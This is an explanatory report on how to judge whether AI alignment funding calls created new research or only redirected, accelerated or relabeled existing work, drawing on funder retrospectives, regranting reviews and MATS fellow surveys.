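# Measuring whether alignment funding calls created new research or redirected existing work

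## What it means for a funding call to create research

AI alignment is research on how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control, as defined in the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute is a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and funds outside research on them. Governments, philanthropies and AI companies fund some alignment research through funding calls, in which the funder publicly invites proposals on stated topics and picks the projects it will pay for.

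A funder of alignment research can easily count its grants, its dollars and, some years later, the papers, but it is much harder to tell how much of the research exists because of the call. A grantee might have done the same project with someone else's money, started it later, or already been doing it under another title. Evaluators therefore ask about the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the grant or the call. *Additionality* is the difference between the research done with the funding and the research that would have happened without it. No one can observe the counterfactual, so every figure for additionality is an inference.

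### The main calls and how much they paid

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, issued the field's first formal call in 2015, after Elon Musk promised it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that nearly 300 applicants competed and 37 teams won. As of July 2015, the institute planned to pay the winners about $7 million over up to three years, or roughly $190,000 a team if paid in full. About $6 million of that came from Musk's donation and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large American philanthropic funder. Not all of the money was for alignment in the narrow sense, since some winners studied AI's effects on the economy or human control of AI-driven weapons.

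Open Philanthropy ran a much bigger call of its own in early 2025, some months before it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months, or substantially more if it received enough good applications. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, and they could fund anything from credits for commercial AI models to a new research organization. Applicants started by submitting a 300-word statement. Open Philanthropy described the call as "partly an experiment to inform us about the demand for funding" and urged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. That is a sensible way to find out who is interested, but it makes the number of applications a weak guide to how many people would have done the work.

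It is hard to determine how much the 2025 call paid out. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the call "helped" more than triple the organization's giving to technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The $157 million includes everything the technical safety team gave, so the call spent at most that much in 2025. Giving rose by $111 million, nearly three times the $40 million planned for the call. The call may have far exceeded its plan, or other grants may have grown as well.

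More figures are available for the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. It opened on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By the 10 September deadline, it had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By the time it announced the winners in February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, which the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute's website for the program, *The Alignment Project*, says it awarded over £27 million in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. That averages about £450,000 per project.

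The institute had also said that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, its website listed applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute still expected to run other academic grants.

AI companies also issue calls, usually smaller ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, chose one group of grantees for its AI Safety Fund from over 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

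The Future of Life Institute funded about one applicant in eight, and the Alignment Project about one in thirteen. These rates reflect how competitive the calls were, but they are very weak evidence of additionality. A funder can be extremely selective and still pick mostly projects that would have gone ahead regardless. Selectivity may even reduce additionality, because reviewers who reward a strong team with a well-developed plan are favoring applicants who could attract another funder. The refused applicants give researchers a comparison group. Regression discontinuity, for example, compares applicants just above and just below the funding line.

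To measure whether a call enlarged the field, an evaluator must first decide what counts as part of the field. Published totals for Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending vary widely depending on that choice, and there are at least three. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in Transformer, a news outlet funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, counted about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects. Open Philanthropy's chief executive gave a figure of $46 million for technical AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together, fourteen times the smallest total. An evaluator who used a narrow boundary before a call and a wide one after it would therefore find large growth even if no researcher had changed what they work on.

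### What a grant can pay for

*New work* is alignment research that nobody would have done without the call. Some funders ask for it explicitly. On its *Grants* page, the UK AI Security Institute tells applicants to its Challenge Fund, a separate program with awards of £50,000 to £200,000, to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The requirement is reasonable, but applicants know they have to make this claim to win funding, and reviewers can't easily check whether it's true.

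*Accelerated work* is research that people would have done anyway, but later. The AI company Thinking Machines openly sought such work in August 2026, when it offered up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invited applications from people already working on a safety project that more credits could speed up.

*Relabeled work* is research that people would have done anyway but describe as alignment to win the grant. This needn't involve dishonesty. A computer scientist who has studied software reliability for a decade can write a truthful paragraph on why it matters for alignment and then carry on as before. By the time of its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy's staff had become more worried about such proposals.

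The remaining two kinds concern people's time. *Redirected effort* is researcher time that moves into alignment from another topic, so it is new to alignment but not to science as a whole. The UK AI Security Institute sought this kind of effort for its Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) asks for expertise from people in many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". The project's grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are working with colleagues to apply mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of AI systems. *Displaced work* is the research that people give up to take on the funded project. If two economists spend a year on AI, they probably do less economics research. Displaced work can also be alignment research, as when a safety researcher drops one project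 for another that fits the call.

A single project can belong under several of these headings. The economists' project may be new work, but the hours they put into it are redirected effort, and whatever they would have written instead is displaced work.

A short public description is seldom enough to classify a project confidently. Another Alignment Project grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to test a training method called Energy Conserving Descent at larger scale. Silverstein developed the method with a collaborator. It should make the outcome of training easier to predict, and the new project includes a study of whether this helps steer models toward aligned behavior. The whole project may have depended on the grant, or the scaling tests may have been going to happen anyway and the money added only the alignment study. Deciding between these would require knowing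 what Silverstein and Ganguli had planned before the call appeared.

*Substitute funding* is money from another source that would have paid for the project if this grant had been refused. Open Philanthropy considered this in 2015 when deciding whether to add to Musk's money. Its staff thought it "relatively likely" that some of the winning projects would otherwise have found other funders, but doubted that most would have. By their account, the call was at the time the first set of grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

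A refused applicant can now apply to more funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eleven, with rough estimates of what each gives to AI safety. Its estimates for Coefficient Giving are about $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. For 2026, it estimates $350 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Still, the sums are so much larger than in 2015 that substitute funding has surely become more common.

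Having another offer has probably not become more common for every applicant. According to the same bulletin, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research and not through applications. When one funder refuses a well-known safety group, the others will already know of it, but they won't know of an economist who has never worked on AI. If that is right, the newcomers whom the Alignment Project wanted to attract are also the applicants least likely to have had another offer. Even a project that could have found money elsewhere might have been smaller or worse with cash alone, because the Alignment Project also offers computing power and time with the institute's own alignment researchers.

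### Project, field and science

Saying that a funding call created research can mean that, without the call, the project would not have happened, the alignment field would have been smaller, or science as a whole would have been smaller.

Even for a single project, asking whether funding created the research requires specifying which funding is imagined absent. In 2015, Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to a call for proposals. Musk's contribution to that round stopped at $6 million, so Open Philanthropy's staff thought it very unlikely that the extra proposals would have won money from the call without the top-up. They also thought that some of the call's winners would have found money elsewhere. Both can be true, because the first judgment imagines the call without Open Philanthropy's grant, while the second imagines a team getting nothing from the call at all. A funder who reports only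 the first will seem to have made more difference than it did.

A funding call's effect on the field can differ from its effect on the project it funds. A project that would never have existed without the call adds nothing to alignment if its researchers would otherwise have spent the same months on equally good alignment research. But a project that another funder would have paid for can still enlarge the field if that funder spends the money it saved on other alignment work.

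A funding call can also affect the field in ways that don't depend on any funded project. Open Philanthropy gave this as a main reason for not worrying much about substitute funding in 2015. Its staff wanted the first call to go well so that talented applicants would not become demoralized and lose interest in AI safety, and they counted the development of the field as a benefit separate from the research output. The argument is plausible, but it makes an evaluator's job harder because a funder can concede that many of its grants changed nothing and still maintain that the call succeeded, on grounds that are much harder to check.

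Redirecting existing effort adds roughly zero hours of research to science as a whole. Total research grows only if the money keeps someone in research who would have left, brings in someone who would never have started, or lets researchers get more done in the same time (with more computing power, say). How much this matters depends on the funder. A philanthropy that considers alignment badly neglected wants mathematicians to switch to it and will count that as a gain. A national science agency is also responsible for mathematics, so it should want to know what mathematical work was lost.

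### A worked example

In this invented example, a funder spends $10 million on 40 projects, each costing $250,000 and taking 2 person-years, where a person-year is one person working full time for a year. The headline result is 80 person-years of alignment research at $125,000 each. Now suppose someone could sort the projects by what would have happened without the call.

| Without the call | Projects | Person-years paid for | Lasting addition to alignment |
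|---|---|---|---|
| Another funder would have paid (substitute funding) | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| The same research under another name (relabeled work) | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| The same research, later (accelerated work) | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| No such project (new work) | 16 | 32 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 80 | 24 |

The last column has 24 and not 32 for new work because 8 of the 32 person-years came from people who would otherwise have done other alignment research. That displaced work has to come off:

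80 − 20 − 12 − 16 − 8 = 24 person-years.

The funder still spent $10 million, so each lasting person-year cost about $417,000, more than three times the headline price. Displaced work is the smallest of the four subtractions here, and asking grantees whether they would have done the project anyway will never reveal it. A grantee could truthfully answer no, and the evaluator would count the project in full even if it had displaced other work.

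The three questions have different answers in this invented example. Without the call, 16 of the 40 projects (40 percent) would not have happened. The alignment field gained 24 of the 80 person-years (30 percent). To work out the gain for science as a whole, suppose that 18 of those 24 person-years came from people who would otherwise have done research in other fields, and 6 from people who would have left research. Science then gained 6 person-years, less than a tenth of the 80.

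The table treats every project as all or nothing to keep the sums readable. In practice, some projects would have gone ahead at half the size without the call, and one researcher's person-year is not worth the same as another's.

### Money freed at other funders

A score of zero is probably too harsh for the ten projects with substitute funding. Without the call, other funders would have paid $2.5 million for them. Those funders still have that money, and how much research the call created depends on what they do with it.

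If they leave it unspent, or spend it on something other than alignment, the total stays at 24 person-years. If they spend it on alignment projects with the same mix as the original 40, it buys 20 person-years on paper, of which 30 percent, or 6, are a lasting addition. The total rises to 30, at about $333,000 each. (The cost of the call is still $10 million, because the other funders would have spent their $2.5 million either way.) A quarter of that second batch would have had substitute funding too, which frees a further $625,000, and so on. If every freed dollar goes back into alignment in the same mix, the total approaches

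24 × (1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) = 24 ÷ (1 − ¼) = 32 person-years,

or $312,500 each. The most favorable case is that the other funders put the $2.5 million into projects that nobody else would have started, staffed by people who would not have done alignment research otherwise. That adds the full 20 and brings the total to 44, at about $227,000 each.

The estimate can nearly double depending on what other funders do with the money they save, and evaluators can't learn what those funders do by studying the call's own grantees.

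There is some reason to doubt the favorable cases at present. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that staff time was the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the same is true of the whole sector. It says dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars, but most of that money depends on a tiny number of people who can find and vet projects. The post is a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking teams, so we should expect some emphasis on the shortage, but the two accounts agree. Where staff time is the limit, another $2.5 million may change very little.

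This objection is weaker than it first appears, because the other funders would also have had to vet those ten projects. The call therefore frees some of their scarce vetting time along with their money, though renewing a grant to a familiar group takes much less time than investigating a new one. The money saved can also leave the field. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports, so a dollar it saves on an alignment grant could go to global health.

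The relabeled projects also free up money. Without the call, another funder, most likely a university or a general science agency, would have paid for those 12 person-years, and it now has up to $1.5 million to spend on other things. Little of that money is likely to go to alignment, but it could raise the call's total addition to science somewhat above the 6 person-years given above.

### When time is short

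The table's zero for accelerated work is correct only in the long run. Suppose every project takes two years and the eight accelerated ones would otherwise have started two years later. At the end of the second year, those eight have produced 16 person-years of research that would not yet exist without the call. With the other 24, the call is ahead by 40 person-years, at $250,000 each. By the end of the fourth year, the eight projects would have been finished even without the call, so the lead is back to 24.

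The choice between the two figures depends on when the research is needed. Coefficient Giving's staff argue that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, and that resources received today are worth more than resources received in two years, partly because organizations need time to hire and expand. A funder who believes this should give accelerated work substantial credit, perhaps nearly as much as new work. A funder who expects several decades of gradual progress can mostly ignore the acceleration. The figure of zero is also right only if researchers who finish two years early return to what they would otherwise have been doing. If some of them start a second alignment project instead, part of the acceleration becomes permanent.

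However, early research can focus on the wrong systems. In 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff noticed that deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's advanced AI, was somewhat under-represented among the projects funded by the Future of Life Institute. Starting a project two years earlier is worth less if the same researchers would have chosen a better question by waiting.

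## What funders found when they looked back at their grants

In April 2017, about a year and a half after the first alignment call's projects began, Open Philanthropy reviewed what had come of the $1,186,000 it had added to the call, and published the result. In a funder retrospective like this one, staff read progress reports, draw on what they learned while making the grants, and judge how the projects turned out. Sometimes they also judge what would have happened without the money. The 2017 review appears to be the only public retrospective that covers most of an alignment call's projects.

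### The 2017 review of the first call

Open Philanthropy's staff mostly described groups of projects rather than naming individual ones, to avoid damaging anyone's reputation. One group consisted of grants to people and organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

| Group | Projects | Staff's view of what would have happened without the call |
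|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | None given |
| Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely to have happened |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely that at least some would have happened |
| Effective altruism groups and individuals | 8 | Somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects |
| The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program | 2 | None given |

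These groups add up to 29 of the 37 projects, or fewer if any project belongs to two of them. At least eight projects are therefore missing from the review.

Only the nine promising projects clearly count as additional. If all the projects without a verdict and most of the policy projects were also additional, the total would be about 28. The call may therefore have made possible anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the projects it funded. That range depends on staff having sorted the projects correctly, and they had relatively low confidence in their judgments because they had not evaluated the projects in depth.

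The group of nine also combines two criteria, since a project had to be both promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise. A weak project that nobody else would have funded is fully additional, but it would not appear in the table. Some of the eight missing projects may be like this.

The staff also tried to work out what their contribution had added to the call. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. The staff thought the institute might have funded some of them without the contribution, by cutting the grants to other teams. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

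Open Philanthropy's staff claimed credit for some projects on different grounds. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers and now chief executive of Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. The staff thought it reasonable to attribute those four largely to their own involvement. That may be right for the four teams, but their proposals may have taken the place of others that the panel would have funded. Amodei's advocacy could have improved the selection of projects without increasing the total amount of research.

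Since the main purpose was to help the field grow, the staff also looked for wider effects. The Future of Life Institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or joined. The call may also have influenced government funders. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had persuaded the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to use some similar language in its own call, and DARPA, the US defense research agency, had started a program on explainable AI. If the 2015 call had helped shift even a small part of those agencies' budgets, that could matter more than all 37 projects. But the staff were unsure whether the call had led the NSF to contact Russell, and they had no specific information connecting it to DARPA's program.

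They thought their funding's marginal effect on these wider benefits was probably relatively small, because the call would have gone ahead without them. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's main contact for the call, believed that taking part had been worth the money but was less sure that it had been worth his time.

The staff had grown more worried about relabeled projects but gave no count of them, and identifying them takes separate tests. They were also surprised that many projects ran for three years on an average of only about $60,000 a year, less than they would expect one graduate student to cost. One possible explanation, which the review does not discuss, is that some grants added to the budgets of research groups that already had other funding for salaries. Such a grant can pay for a real change of direction or help pay for what the group was already doing.

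### How a successful grant can add little

Reviewers more often ask whether a grant succeeded. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers 23 grants from a fund that supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including risks from AI. At least two years after the grants, Sempere, working from outside the fund, searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two online forums and judged whether the project had gone better or worse than expected. He left out five further grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

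| Outcome | Grants | Funding | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 percent) did at least as well as expected. Without the six that Sempere could find little about, the rate would be 11 of 17, or 65 percent. Neither figure is quite fair, because when he followed up on some of the obscure grants, a few turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The success rate disappointed Sempere at first, though he added that a fund betting on a few big wins should expect many failures.

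None of these ratings depends on what the grantee would have done without the money. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected and put the cost at about 7 cents a view. He also noted that Miles was earning about $12,000 a year from Patreon supporters, and probably something from advertising, so the fund deserved only part of the credit. Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap.

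Dividing the credit among the people who paid doesn't show what Miles would have made on the Patreon money alone. He was already making videos before the grant. If he would have made only two of the nine without it, the grant added seven. If he would have made all nine anyway, just as well and just as soon, its additionality was zero, however many people watched them.

Sempere's other published example is a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a community center in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organizer, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told him that the grant had kept the center going until 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere rated this grant only as successful as expected, one step below the videos, but the evidence for its additionality is stronger. He got that evidence by writing to the grantee, since a web search rarely shows what someone would have done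 without a grant.

A grant can also fail and be fully additional. If a researcher tests an idea that nobody else would have tested, and it turns out to be wrong, the research is still new work, and the negative result may be useful.

Choosing grants that are likely to succeed may sometimes mean funding work that would have happened anyway. Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to fare significantly better. He suggested a pattern in which people do something for free, show that they can do it, and later get paid for it. A fund that learns from its success rate will pick more of these people. They are also the most likely to continue without a grant, though perhaps only in the evenings and at half the speed.

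### Manifund's regrants

Manifund, a charitable funding platform, has judged some of its grants by whether the money changed anything. It gives experts, called regrantors, budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to spend on projects they choose, rather than running a usual funding call. Jesse Richardson's 2025 piece *What makes a good "regrant"?* discusses three grants that seemed especially good and three that seemed poor fits for the program. In a note in the piece, a colleague writes that Manifund wants regranting to be "counterfactually moving funds towards projects that wouldn't have them otherwise".

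One of Manifund's favorite regrants went to the group that became Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. In late 2023, four regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues $143,200, their first research funding, to test whether this approach to alignment was workable. The group later raised much more, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson thought they would probably have raised this later money without Manifund. On this view, Manifund brought Timaeus into existence several months sooner and with more financial security. The funding therefore largely accelerated work, and Manifund rated it highly because it thinks months matter in AI safety.

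Hoogland gave the regrant more credit. He was fairly sure that Manifund's public support had played a significant role in winning the later money. Manifund similarly wrote, in its description of the 2025 program, that two regrantors' public comments had likely helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson and Hoogland could both be right if the comments made the later grant larger but Timaeus would have received one anyway. But their accounts imply quite different estimates of what the $143,200 achieved. On Richardson's account it bought a few months, while on Hoogland's it also bought some of the research that the next $500,000 paid for.

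Timaeus also appears in MATS's account of its own impact. MATS pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and Hoogland had been through the program. In a comment on Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, quoted Hoogland as evidence of the program's effect. Hoogland thought something like the Timaeus research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. Evan Hubinger, the main Manifund funder, had mentored Hoogland at MATS and so knew his abilities. MATS and Manifund could both be right about their own contributions, since the early start may have needed both. An evaluator who added the two speedups together would count some of the same months twice.

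The three regrants that were poor fits totaled $550,000, against $189,200 for the three favorites. Epoch AI received $200,000 for a new benchmark, a publishing platform from the Center for AI Safety received $250,000, and SaferAI, which works on risk management, received $100,000. Epoch already had significant funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The money for the publishing platform came from the budget of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, so Richardson thought a direct donation might have made more sense. Hendrycks objected to this example because the platform was only a couple of weeks old.

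The SaferAI regrant is harder to judge. Richardson counted it against the regrant that SaferAI had several other funders. But Adam Gleave, who made the regrant, pointed out that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money, which limited its other options. An organization with several funders may still be unable to replace a particular grant.

Six hand-picked cases can't show how often regrants are additional, and Richardson had low confidence in the judgments. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* also looks back from within the program. Its author was the first donor to nearly all of the chosen projects, most of which later received significant money from others. The author also turned down some exciting projects because more expert grantmakers could easily assess them, and other funders paid for all of these. This suggests that good projects did have substitute funding,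 although the projects turned down were ones that others were well placed to judge. On the other hand, the author claimed to be the reason three people asked for any funding at all.

### Reviews of later calls

Several of the larger recent calls seem to have no public review. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for research on aligning AI systems that exceed human abilities, but OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of how the grants turned out. It did publish one for a different program, on public input into how AI should behave. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* summarizes the work of ten teams, shares their code, and describes lessons such as how often public opinion changes. Staffing may partly explain the difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) relays a report in The New Yorker that OpenAI had dissolved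 its superalignment team, whose staff would have been the natural people to write a review.

Coefficient Giving does not seem to have reviewed its 2025 call for technical safety research either. In the call, it wrote that its staff had seen many researchers switch into safety research in earlier years and produce impactful work. This is a claim about redirected effort, but Coefficient Giving gave no number. A funder is also more likely to notice the people who switched with its money than those who switched without it.

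The Alignment Project's first grants date from February 2026, so it is too early to review their results. The UK AI Security Institute lists 15 partners in the fund, including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Microsoft. When the results are reviewed, each partner will have to separate the effect of its own money from that of the whole call, as Open Philanthropy tried to do in 2017.

Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reviews a call for organizations that help people move into careers with a large social benefit. Little of the call concerned AI, and global health was the most common cause. The review reports 474 applications and 28 grants worth $13,075,301. The staff had planned to spend about $5 million and had put the chance of receiving more than 40 applications at only 25 percent. In the review, published while they were still awarding the grants,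 they forecast that each dollar would produce about $5,500 of social benefit and warned that the figure was early and uncertain.

The review does not discuss what the grantees would have done without the money. It reports that many of the strongest applications came from outside effective altruism, including several from organizations new to the staff. This shows an advantage of open calls, which can find candidates that a staff's own searches have missed. But an organization that is new to one funder may already be well known to others. The grantees include a World Bank fellowship and a program at Johns Hopkins University, both at institutions with plenty of other sources of money.

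The Future Fund (2022), a philanthropy funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was more direct about substitute funding when it reported on its first few months. Its open call drew over 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants worth $27 million, of which 15, worth about $5 million, were for AI. The staff thought the call had gone somewhat worse than expected. They had spent far more, about $73 million, on projects they found themselves. They had expected from the start that the best of these projects would largely get funded anyway, and they said their experience had been broadly consistent with that. The fund ended when FTX collapsed that November.

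### What funders know, and why they may judge themselves kindly

Coefficient Giving may know much more than it has published. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 AI safety training programs and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact internally several times, in great detail, but had never shared the investigations publicly. He expected, but did not claim to know, that it had done the same for its other large grantees. He did not say what the investigations had found or whether they had estimated a counterfactual. Kidd has an interest in this claim, because careful private reviews would make his program's funding look better justified.

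Kidd first argued that an independent analysis was not necessarily better than Coefficient Giving's own. After other commenters objected, he wrote that one by a capable team would obviously be preferable, but that such a team would need expertise in AI safety strategy, which is hard to hire. ML4Good, which runs training courses, has since published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. It said that Thomas-Walters's audit had prompted it to do so.

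A funder has records that outsiders can't find by searching, such as refused proposals, reviewers' scores and grantees' progress reports. Open Philanthropy could count the projects below the bar in 2015 because its staff had taken part in the selection. Sempere, searching from outside, learned very little about grants that made up more than a third of the money. A grantmaker may also know the applicants personally, as Hubinger knew Hoogland.

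There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Sempere kept most of his assessments private because a bad public review could hurt people who had taken a sensible risk and failed, and because some of his judgments might be wrong. But the secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the conclusions. Open Philanthropy did not name the nine projects it thought unlikely to have happened otherwise, so nobody can ask those researchers whether they agree.

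Even a funder with full access to its own files has to guess what would have happened without a grant, and the people guessing are often those who made it. The 2017 review relies heavily on the impressions of Lempel and of Daniel Dewey, who had helped the Future of Life Institute run the call. The institute's staff also read the review before publication. The need to raise money can add to the pressure to judge grants favorably. Richardson's piece on Manifund's regrants, for example, includes an appeal to donors to fund the next round.

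*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives some evidence of how well Open Philanthropy's staff judge their own grants, across all of its causes together. When recommending a grant, staff often write down forecasts, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto examined the 743 forecasts that staff had marked true or false by then. Overall, events happened about as often as staff had expected. Forecasts made with more than 90 percent confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. Prieto also warned that the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and might unconsciously choose easy predictions or resolve unclear ones favorably.

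This record is fairly reassuring about funders' forecasts of milestones, but less so about their judgments of additionality. A funder can check whether a grantee hired two researchers by December, but once it has paid, it can't check whether the project would have happened without the grant. A grantmaker who always overestimates additionality gets no correction, so unflattering judgments deserve more weight than flattering ones. The unflattering ones include Open Philanthropy's view that its marginal effect was probably small and Richardson's view that Timaeus would probably have found its later money anyway. Funders could get some feedback by forecasting what each applicant will do if refused, then checking the forecasts for those they refuse.

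## What grantees say they would have done without the money

Funders have to guess what an applicant would have done without a grant, but an evaluator can ask the applicant, who at least knows what they were planning when the call appeared and whether anyone else had offered to fund it. The answers depend heavily on when the question is asked and who asks it. Before the award, applicants have every reason to say that the project needs this grant. Afterwards that incentive is weaker, but grantees may want another grant, and by then they have to imagine what they would have done without the first one.

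None of the funders behind the large alignment calls seems to have published a survey asking grantees what they would have done without the money. The nearest public evidence comes from two training programs, MATS and AI Safety Camp, which help people start doing alignment research.

### Promises in the application

The UK AI Security Institute's £5 million Challenge Fund asked applicants for research that would not happen without its money. The UK government's press release launching the fund in March 2025, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, was less strict, saying that reviewers would judge proposals on their potential impact and give priority to innovations that needed the support. A project with another likely funder should be ineligible under the first wording, but could still win under the second if it was promising enough.

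For the Alignment Project, which opened less than five months later, the UK AI Security Institute published five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team was likely to deliver. None concerned what would happen without the grant. Innovation comes closest, but a team may well pursue an original idea anyway. Applicants did have to justify their budget in at most 200 words, and the institute told them in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) to include why their organization needed the money. They could combine the grant with money from other funders if they declared it.

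The AI Security Institute also encouraged applicants the Challenge Fund had rejected to apply to the Alignment Project. Some of them had presumably said, sincerely, that their research would not happen without the Challenge Fund, but by the end of July the same institute was offering them another chance at funding. Such a claim depends partly on what other funders will do, which applicants are poorly placed to predict.

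Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) does not seem to have asked for a promise, and even listed six other funding programs that applicants might try. It also suggested that someone could apply for start-up money for a university job while considering a job in industry instead. A funder that asked this person about their alternatives would learn something useful, provided that admitting to the industry job didn't hurt the application.

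In its *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 Proposal Guidelines*, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) asked applicants a more factual question: whether they already had funding for a similar project, or were seeking it elsewhere for the same one. ARIA could check the answer with the other funders. A "yes" is a clear warning that the project might have been funded anyway, but a "no" is weaker evidence that it wouldn't have been, since the applicant may not have tried anyone else yet.

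Applicants soon learn which answers get funded, whatever the question. The post *Grant applications and grand narratives* describes a choice between exaggerating a project's impact and going unfunded. In its example, an applicant seeking money to review the literature on stimulants felt led by the form to describe a much larger project, then noticed and cut the extra part before submitting. That complaint is about claims of impact, but requiring applicants to claim that the work would not happen without the grant probably has the same effect.

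### What MATS fellows reported

MATS is a research training fellowship, not a funding call. It chooses people more than projects, and its fellows get a mentor, an office and housing as well as a stipend. Its surveys are useful for studying self-reports, but a funder can't apply their percentages to a grant.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 responses, a rate of 46 percent. According to MATS, 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program.

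That percentage presumably covers only the respondents who had published alignment research, about 49 people, or 68 percent of respondents. It can't cover all respondents, because then 56 people would have given one of the two answers, more than had published. With the smaller base, about 38 people gave one of them, which is 53 percent of respondents and 24 percent of all alumni.

The figure is hard to use because it combines "possibly" with "probably". Suppose "possibly" means a 20 percent chance that the publication would not have happened, and "probably" means an 80 percent chance. If each of the 38 people had one publication in mind, MATS was responsible for about 8 publications if they all meant "possibly" and about 30 if they all meant "probably". The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, so some may have taken much less work than a conference paper.

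Ten percent said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said one to six months. Eight percent said the publication was of "much higher" quality. These shares may overlap with the 78 percent, because respondents could apparently tick several answers. One alum, describing two conferences they had organized, ticked that probably no version would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped it up by less than six months and by more than six months. The answers may refer to different conferences, but an evaluator cannot tell from them whether either conference was new or accelerated.

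Asking about a publication also misses displaced work, such as another alignment paper the respondent would have written instead. MATS asked a better question for this purpose at the start of its winter 2023–24 program. It asked its 63 fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS did not exist.

| Most likely activity without MATS | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
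| Work at a technology company, not on alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |
| Other answers | 29% |

At least 37 percent of grantees expected to do alignment research anyway, though the program could still make their research better or faster. The 21 percent who would have been at a technology company redirected their effort, at least for the length of the program.

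The 2024 survey found a little displaced work, because MATS asked alumni whether the program had harmed any of their outcomes. One thought that without the program they would have spent more time learning to code, and later some time on another strand of alignment theory. Another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. MATS deserves credit for asking this and publishing the criticism.

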